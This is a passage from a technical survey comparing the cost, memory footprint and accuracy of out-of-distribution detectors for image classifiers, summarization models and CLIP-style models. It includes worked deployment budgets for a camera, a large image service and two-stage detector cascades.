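| Wang and colleagues | RTX 3090 | 1,281,167 × 2,048 | more than 1, inferred | detector only, inferred | 8.26 ms | ClaFR, 0.012 ms |
| Gursoy and Mansard | H100 | 50,000 × 512 | not in the runtime table | whole benchmark run, with setup | 380.4 s | MSP, 25.6 s |
| *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, MNIST | RTX 5080 | 211 MB in 16-bit floats | probably 128 | search over altered images | 1.12 ms | energy, 0.89 ms |

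Wang and colleagues' times must exclude the network's forward pass, because no RTX 3090 could run ResNet-50 in 0.012 ms. Without the forward pass, the nearest-neighbour detector takes about 690 times as long as ClaFR, which is useful to know for someone improving the detectors. For someone deciding which one to install, the ratio for the full path from image to score is more useful, and it is only about 9 if the forward pass takes 1 ms.

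The search must also have handled several images together, since it took 8.26 ms per image and an RTX 3090 needs about 11 ms to read the bank once. The 20 GiB of storage discussed earlier could mean either 64-bit floats or a second copy of the bank. The search time points to 64-bit floats, though not conclusively, because it implies about 0.64 trillion FLOPs per second, which is close to the card's limit for 64-bit floats but a small fraction of its limit for 32-bit floats.

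Absolute times measured in one setting do not predict those in another. Sun and colleagues' search ran at about 1.6 trillion FLOPs per second, 45 times as fast as Liu and Qin's. Extrapolating from the CIFAR-10 result gives a search time of 146 ms per image for the full ImageNet bank, but Sun and colleagues measured 3.27 ms.

In every source, however time was measured, searching a full bank for nearest neighbours takes longer than computing a logit score, and the difference is clearly within the noise only on ModelNet10. Search time also grows with the size of the bank, as the formula predicts. It increases with feature length across Liu and Qin's two networks, and with the number of stored images in the tests of MODE described earlier. The measured differences among logit scores are either too small to matter or due to how the scores were coded.

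Mahalanobis detectors are not consistently faster or slower than nearest-neighbour detectors. Mahalanobis was slower in the tests by Sun and colleagues and by Liu and Qin. In the canonicalization paper, it was faster on MNIST, with a relative time of 1.05 against 1.26, and slower on EMNIST, with 1.40 against 1.21. The canonicalization paper and Liu and Qin both used a Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers, so neither gives the time for a single layer with precomputed class terms.

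## Choosing a detector within a latency and memory budget

Running times published for one machine are a poor guide to running times on another, so an operator can't choose a detector just by looking up the fastest. The operator can still use the cost sheet to rule out some detectors before running any code.

1. Write down the limits: the time the detector may add at the batch size the system will use, the memory each server can spare, the time available for setup, and which data and model outputs the detector can use.
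2. Strike out every detector whose cost sheet breaks a limit.
3. Compare the accuracy of the remaining detectors on the actual model, using ID images and stand-in OOD images.
4. Time the two or three best on the actual hardware.

The second step takes minutes and often removes most of the list. The memory row below uses the reference configuration.

| Limit | Detectors it rules out |
|---|---|
| The model returns only probabilities | all except MSP, GEN and other entropies |
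| No access to training images | Mahalanobis, ViM, CADRef, kernel PCA, nearest neighbours |
| The runtime can't compute gradients | ODIN |
| No time for another forward pass | ODIN, TriScore, Mahalanobis computed class by class |
| Less than 100 MB of spare memory | nearest neighbours, even with 1% of the bank |
| The same image must always get the same score | OODD, DART |

A detector may exceed the latency or memory budget because of its implementation rather than the method itself, as can happen with the class-by-class Mahalanobis calculation, so it is worth checking which is responsible before ruling the detector out.

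In the third step, a small difference in accuracy is weak evidence that one detector is better. If a detector accepts 40% of 500 OOD images, that figure has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Scoring the same images with both detectors makes the comparison more precise, but a one-point difference is still usually too small to separate them, and the operator can choose the one that needs less time or memory. The stand-in images should include some that resemble the training classes and some that don't, because detectors often rank differently on the two kinds.

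### What extra cost buys on four networks

Gursoy and Mansard compared TriScore with 15 other detectors on four ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). They used two near-OOD datasets, whose classes are similar to ImageNet's (SSB-Hard and NINCO), and three far-OOD datasets, which differ more (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). The table gives the average AUROC in percent for seven of the detectors, with near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it. The memory figures are for ResNet-50.

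| Detector | Stored state | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 76.0 / 85.2 | 82.6 / 91.7 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| Energy | none | 75.9 / 89.5 | 88.5 / 95.7 | 62.4 / 79.0 | 73.2 / 81.3 |
| GEN | two settings | 76.9 / 89.8 | 89.2 / 96.5 | 76.3 / 91.3 | 79.0 / 91.0 |
| SCALE | one setting | 81.4 / 96.5 | 86.1 / 96.0 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 68.6 / 72.8 |
| CADRef | about 8 MB | 79.7 / 96.3 | 83.6 / 96.3 | 78.1 / 92.3 | 78.2 / 92.5 |
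| ViM | 8.6 MB | 72.1 / 92.7 | 83.9 / 96.6 | 77.0 / 92.8 | 75.2 / 93.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10.5 GB | 71.1 / 90.2 | 83.4 / 97.3 | 74.1 / 90.8 | 71.6 / 89.4 |

The most computationally demanding detector in the table is rarely the best. On ResNet-50, SCALE beats nearest neighbours on all five datasets. The gap is widest on SSB-Hard (77.3% against 62.6%) and very small on Textures (97.6% against 97.1%).

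On ViT-B/16 the order reverses. SCALE's AUROC on iNaturalist is only 73.7%, compared with 91.5% for nearest neighbours and 95.7% for ViM. This is partly because SCALE builds on the energy score, which also does badly on this network. It is probably also because SCALE compares sums of features. A vision transformer's final features can partly cancel when summed because they can have either sign, while ResNet-50's are never negative.

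GEN performs well on all four networks, although it adds only about 9,000 operations. It beats nearest neighbours on near-OOD images on every network, and the two are within two points of each other on far-OOD images. Averaged over the four networks, GEN reaches 86.2% and nearest neighbours 83.5%. On textures, however, nearest neighbours beat GEN on every network, by 9.5 points on ResNet-50 and by 1 to 2.4 points on the others. This may be because a close-up of a woven or cracked surface can raise one class score even though its feature vector lies far from those of the training images.

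CADRef has the highest average of the 16 detectors, 87.1%, and it also runs quickly. Excluding setup, it finished Gursoy and Mansard's CIFAR-10 benchmark in 25.5 seconds, against 25.6 for MSP. Its main drawback is that setup requires access to the training images.

Running the network more than once did not improve accuracy on ordinary OOD images. TriScore, which uses three forward passes, averages 82.7%, below GEN. It does better than GEN on images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier err. Over ten such attacks and four networks, its average AUROC is 65.8%, compared with 63.3% for GEN and 57.8% for nearest neighbours. These attacks targeted only the classifier, and TriScore did not withstand attacks designed to fool TriScore itself. The two extra passes therefore add 2.5 points over GEN only when the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

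Combining detectors that need little compute and memory with more demanding ones can do slightly better. A ranking that merged GEN, MSP and nearest neighbours averaged 66.8% on the attacked images, but it needs the full feature bank for every input.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reaches similar conclusions about architecture on smaller datasets. It compares VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with a fine-tuned vision transformer on training sets of 10 to 200 classes. It uses rank tests to find groups of detectors that are statistically tied for first place. It also sorts the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in a separate model's feature space.

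On VGG-13, the energy score, the maximum logit and NNGuide did best on near-OOD images. On mid- and far-OOD images, fDBD, NNGuide and class-typical matching, which compares a feature with typical features of each class, did best. On the transformer, GradNorm and kernel PCA stayed near the top at all three distances. The paper didn't measure cost, but we can compare these detectors using the earlier counts. Only NNGuide has to search a feature bank.

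Such a ranking is a poor guide to performance on another model, as GradNorm's results show. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, Gursoy and Mansard measured AUROCs between 35.6% and 45.0% for GradNorm, worse than guessing on all five datasets. The two studies also used different training data and numbers of classes. In the smaller study, GradNorm gained most from first projecting each feature onto the main directions of its predicted class, which requires storing those directions. Storing 50 directions for each of 1,000 classes, with features of length 2,048, would take 410 MB.

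The same paper tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with different units randomly switched off and combines the predictions. It ranked inputs from most to least trusted and averaged the error among accepted inputs over all cut-offs. With the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, the lowest error with dropout was 1% to 3% lower than the lowest without it on all eight OOD datasets. With the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, dropout was worse on seven of the eight. Fifty full passes of ResNet-50 take 410 GFLOPs, which is a lot of computation for a 1% to 3% reduction in error.

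MSP and GEN, which take little compute, were also among the best scores on both architectures at finding ID images that the model had misclassified. An operator who wants to catch these mistakes as well as unfamiliar inputs has another reason to keep one of them.

The best detector to test first therefore depends on the network. SCALE is a good first choice for a ResNet-50, and GEN for a RegNet or a vision transformer. For a vision transformer, CADRef and ViM are also worth testing if the training images are available. If texture-like inputs are a particular concern, the comparison should include a detector that uses features.

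### A camera at 30 frames per second

A small board might have 2 GB of memory, shared by its processor and graphics chip, and a memory bandwidth of 25 GB per second. At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 33 ms. If capturing and resizing an image takes 5 ms and running ResNet-50 takes 20 ms, about 8 ms remain for the detector.

| Detector | Minimum added time per frame | Within budget? |
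|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, energy, GEN, SCALE, fDBD | less than 0.1 ms | yes |
| ViM | 0.3 ms | yes |
| Mahalanobis, precomputed | 1.0 ms | yes |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of the bank | 4.2 ms | yes, with little to spare |
| Mahalanobis, class by class | about 20 ms | no |
| TriScore | about 40 ms | no |
| ODIN | 40 to 60 ms | no |
| Nearest neighbours, full bank | – | no, exceeds memory |

The times for ViM, the precomputed Mahalanobis detector and the small bank are the stored bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. The times for the detectors that exceed the budget come from comparing their arithmetic with ResNet-50's. None of these times include software overhead, which can take longer than the calculation itself on a slow processor.

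A detector's overhead is more noticeable when the network runs on a GPU, because the GPU speeds up the network but not any detector code that still runs on the CPU. If the network's time falls from 200 ms to 20 ms and the detector's stays at 5 ms, the detector's share of the total rises from 2% to 20%. If the score is a simple formula, adding it to the network's computation graph before exporting the model avoids this problem.

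A detector that is too slow to score every frame can still score some of them. TriScore's extra 40 ms could be spread over five successive frames, using the spare 8 ms in each, if the software can pause and resume the extra passes. TriScore would then produce a score about six times per second. That may be often enough to detect that a vehicle has left the roads it was trained on, but not to detect an animal that jumps in front of it.

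The usual threshold is a bigger problem than the added milliseconds. At this frame rate, a detector that accepts 95% of ID images would raise 1.5 false alarms per second. Accepting 99.99% would reduce this to about one every five or six minutes. To set that threshold, the operator needs far more than 10,000 ID frames, and they must come from varied scenes because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The operator should also compare detectors by the share of OOD frames they catch at that threshold, because FPR95 is measured at the 95% threshold, which this camera won't use.

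### An image service with 50 million training images

The next example is a service with 50 million training images, 10,000 classes and features of length 1,024. Its network needs as much arithmetic as ResNet-50. Like the example card used earlier, each graphics card has 80 GB of memory, reads 1 TB per second and sustains 20 trillion FLOPs per second. The service scores images one at a time as users upload them, and the detector can take at most 20 ms per image. It also has to score an archive of 100 million images, which it can do in large batches.

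| Detector | Stored state | One image, minimum time | Whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, full bank | 205 GB | 68 ms on three cards | 142 card-hours |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of the bank | 2.0 GB | 2.0 ms | 1.4 card-hours |
| Mahalanobis, precomputed | 45 MB | 0.05 ms | 2 card-minutes |
| GEN | two settings | less than 0.01 ms | less than 1 second |

The full bank exceeds the latency limit for single images, because three cards still take 68 ms to read their parts of it. Cutting that to 20 ms would require 11 cards per copy of the bank. For the archive, the full bank requires too much arithmetic. An exhaustive search would take more than 12 times as long as running the network on all 100 million images, which takes about 11 card-hours.

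An approximate index over the full bank could meet the time limit, but it would still need 205 GB of storage. A 1% sample meets both the time and memory limits and still contains 500,000 vectors, an average of 50 per class. Rare classes may need a guaranteed minimum number of vectors.

The smaller options are more attractive when the network is retrained often. Each change to its feature layers means extracting the features again, which takes 5.7 card-hours for all 50 million but three and a half minutes for a 1% sample. GEN needs only a new threshold after such a change.

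The full bank is still useful as a reference during testing. Searching it for 10,000 test images takes less than a minute of arithmetic, so the operator can measure how much accuracy the detector loses by searching only the sample. If the loss is within the noise, or if GEN does as well on this network, there is no reason to store the other 203 GB.

### A text model that can stop before it writes

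A detector that checks the input to a text-generating model can save more time than it adds, because the system can skip generation for inputs the detector rejects. The model generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which usually takes much longer than reading the input. A detector that scores a classifier's logits can't save time this way, because the classifier has already run.

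*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors at both points. Its main experiment used PEGASUS, a summarization model whose encoder reads the text and whose decoder writes the summary. The ID data were BBC news articles, and the OOD data were articles from other news sources, Reddit posts and casual dialogues.

The encoder produces one vector per token. The Mahalanobis detector averages these into a single vector, which can remove a difference between ID and OOD texts. Suppose every ID text has two token vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while every OOD text has (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Every text then averages to (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate ID from OOD.

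AP-OOD learns a set of query vectors instead. In its simplest form, it does the following for each query w.

1. Take the dot product of w with each token vector.
2. Apply a softmax to the dot products, multiplied by a setting β, to get one weight per token.
3. Average the dot products with these weights.
4. Subtract the corresponding value for the training texts and square the difference.

The sum of the squares measures how unusual the text is. When β is zero, every token gets the same weight, and with enough queries the method becomes the Mahalanobis distance.

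PEGASUS has token vectors of length 1,024, and in the main experiments AP-OOD has as many parameters as the Mahalanobis detector's matrix, about 1.05 million (4.2 MB). To score a text, AP-OOD compares every token with every query. For 512 tokens and 1,024 queries, this takes 1.1 GFLOPs, about 500 times as much arithmetic as the Mahalanobis distance of one averaged vector. The encoder's matrix multiplications take about 200 GFLOPs for the same text, so AP-OOD adds about 0.5%. On an A100, Hofmann and colleagues found AP-OOD slower than the Mahalanobis detector but still much faster than the encoder.

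AP-OOD also takes more resources to set up. Hofmann and colleagues trained it on 100,000 ID texts. If each text had 512 tokens, storing all token vectors as 32-bit floats would take 210 GB, compared with 410 MB for one average vector per text.

The table gives the average FPR95 over the four OOD datasets.

| Detector | From the input | From the generated summary |
|---|---|---|
| AP-OOD | 4.7% | 16.3% |
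| Deep SVDD | 27.8% | 32.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 39.7% | 41.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 60.6% | 39.0% |
| Entropy | – | 56.3% |
| Perplexity | – | 63.2% |

Deep SVDD trains a small network to map in-distribution inputs close to a single point. Perplexity measures how improbable an output is under the model that generated it. AP-OOD is more accurate when it scores before the summary is generated than after. Nearest neighbours are more accurate after generation, but using them then doesn't save the time spent generating the summary.

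AP-OOD's extra arithmetic improves detection mainly on texts that are similar to the in-distribution data. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, FPR95 falls from 92.2% with the Mahalanobis detector to 12.9% with AP-OOD. For the Reddit posts and dialogues, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 is already below 3%, which leaves little room for improvement.

The time saved depends on the share of OOD requests. At the thresholds behind the table, AP-OOD stops 95.3% of OOD requests before generation, and the Mahalanobis detector stops 60.3%. If generation takes one second and 10% of requests are OOD, AP-OOD saves an average of 95 ms per request and the Mahalanobis detector saves 60 ms. AP-OOD can therefore take up to 35 ms longer per request than the Mahalanobis detector before it becomes slower overall. Both detectors also stop 5% of ID requests, which saves time but counts as a loss because those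 users get no summary.

Early scoring works less well for translation. On an English-to-French model, AP-OOD's average FPR95 was 75.3% from the input and 70.4% from the output. Scoring the input first would stop only about a quarter of OOD requests, saving about 25 ms per request under the same assumptions. Perplexity had an FPR95 of 77.1% and needs only the probabilities that the decoder already computes.

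In models without a separate encoder, such as those used in chatbots, the pass that reads the prompt supplies both the token vectors for AP-OOD and the probabilities for perplexity. In a test on Pythia-160M, a small model of this kind, AP-OOD had a much better AUROC than perplexity (86.7% against 77.6%) but only a slightly better FPR95 (55.8% against 59.3%). The perplexity of the prompt is therefore a reasonable first choice when memory or setup time is limited.

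### Class prompts instead of training images

Vision-language models such as CLIP have an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. A detector can turn each class name into a short prompt, encode it once and compare every image with the resulting vectors, so setup needs no training images. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, each vector has length 512. The vectors for 1,000 class prompts take up 2.0 MB, while a bank of features from all the ImageNet training images would take up 2.6 GB.

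*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares several detectors of this kind. MCM uses the largest softmax probability over the class prompts. NegLabel adds 10,000 prompts for words unrelated to any class and measures how much of the probability falls on the real classes. AdaNeg also collects image features while the system runs.

Hu and colleagues' method starts with NegLabel's vectors and adjusts them during use. They argue that text vectors represent typical images poorly because part of each text vector points in directions that image features never take. The method moves the class vectors to fit a new image better if the image's NegLabel score is at least 0.95, moves the other 10,000 vectors if the score is at most 0.05, and otherwise leaves all the vectors unchanged.

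| Detector | Stored vectors | Memory | FPR95 | AUROC, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 1,000 | 2.0 MB | 43.9% | 60.1 / 84.8 |
| NegLabel | 11,000 | 22.5 MB | 25.4% | 75.2 / 94.9 |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 22,000 | 45 MB | 18.9% | 76.7 / 96.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | 11,000, or 22,000 with the original prompts | 22.5 or 45 MB | 12.8% | 85.8 / 97.7 |

FPR95 is an average over iNaturalist, Textures and two scene datasets, while the AUROC figures use OpenOOD's near and far datasets. Hu and colleagues state that their method needs half as much memory as AdaNeg. But the method computes NegLabel's score from the original text vectors for every image, so a running system has to keep those vectors too, for a total of 45 MB.

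Scoring reportedly took 107 seconds with the new method and 193 seconds with AdaNeg on an A800 graphics processor, not counting feature extraction. However, AdaNeg's times on the four tests add up to only 162 seconds, so the new method is probably about 1.5 times as fast as AdaNeg rather than 1.8 times. Each test includes the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so the new method adds little time, less than 1 ms per image.

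On OpenOOD's near datasets, SCALE reaches 81.4% with an ordinary ResNet-50. The three older methods in the table all score lower, and only the new method scores higher. However, Hu and colleagues' comparison uses different networks for different methods. Its figures for SCALE match Gursoy and Mansard's for ResNet-50, its figures for GEN match theirs for Swin-T, and the prompt-based detectors use CLIP. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, which probably included many of the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

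Prompts add little computation only if the system already runs a vision-language model. The ViT-B/16 encoder takes about 35 GFLOPs per image, more than four times as much as ResNet-50, so adding it solely for OOD detection would add more computation than ODIN does. If the encoder is already running and scores must stay reproducible, NegLabel is the better choice because its vectors never change.

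### A cheap score first, an expensive one for some inputs

An operator doesn't have to choose a single detector. A cheap score can handle every input and pass only the doubtful ones to an expensive detector. If the first stage costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂, and a share p of inputs goes on to the second stage, the expected cost per input is

c₁ + p · c₂

TriScore is not a design of this kind, because it computes all three of its scores for every input.

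The saving depends on how small p can be without letting too many OOD inputs through. Gursoy and Mansard's version of FPR95 measures this directly. It is the share of ID images above a threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images. If nearly all traffic is ID, that share is the p required for the first stage. The table lists this share for GEN.

| Network | SSB-Hard | NINCO | Textures | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
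|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 55% | 46% | 35% | 26% |
| RegNet | 59% | 34% | 30% | 16% | 6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82% | 59% | 38% | 35% | 23% |
| Swin-T | 79% | 48% | 45% | 33% | 21% |

For the image service with 50 million training images, searching the full bank for the whole archive took 142 card-hours. The second stage would take about 9 card-hours with p = 6%, as for RegNet and iNaturalist. It would take 117 with p = 82%, as for ViT-B/16 and SSB-Hard, so the first stage would hardly be worth building.

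An operator has to choose p without knowing which OOD inputs will arrive. On ViT-B/16, a first stage that passes on 30% of ID images would also pass on more than 95% of the iNaturalist images, but less than 95% of the images from each of the other four datasets. The second stage doesn't score inputs that the first accepts. If the first stage accepts 5% of OOD inputs and the second accepts 40% of the rest, the pair accepts 43%, and even a perfect second detector couldn't reduce the pair's rate below 5%.

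A first stage based on logits or probabilities accepts images to which the model confidently assigns a wrong class, and these are the images for which a second detector based on features would be most useful. On ResNet-50, nearest neighbours separate Textures from ImageNet with an AUROC of 97.1%, against 87.6% for GEN, but a first stage with GEN and a small p would prevent many of the texture images from reaching the nearest-neighbour detector. Scoring a random 1% of the accepted inputs with the second detector gives some warning of these errors. With p = 30%, this increases the second stage's computation by about 2%.

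The second threshold needs resetting as well. If the first stage sends 30% of ID inputs to the second and the system may reject 5% of all ID inputs, the second stage can reject one in six of those it receives, so the second detector's usual threshold will normally be too lenient. The operator should set the threshold on the ID validation images that reach the second stage, then measure the accuracy of the pair. It can't be calculated from the detectors' separate accuracies, because two detectors with the same FPR95 may miss the same images or different ones.

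The average added time is also the wrong figure to check against a strict latency limit. If 5% of requests go to a search that takes 68 ms, the average added time is 3.4 ms, but the 99th percentile is at least 68 ms. Two stages don't reduce the memory needed, because the second detector must have its whole bank available for any doubtful input. Two stages are therefore most useful for bulk work, where total computing time matters more than the wait for any one image.
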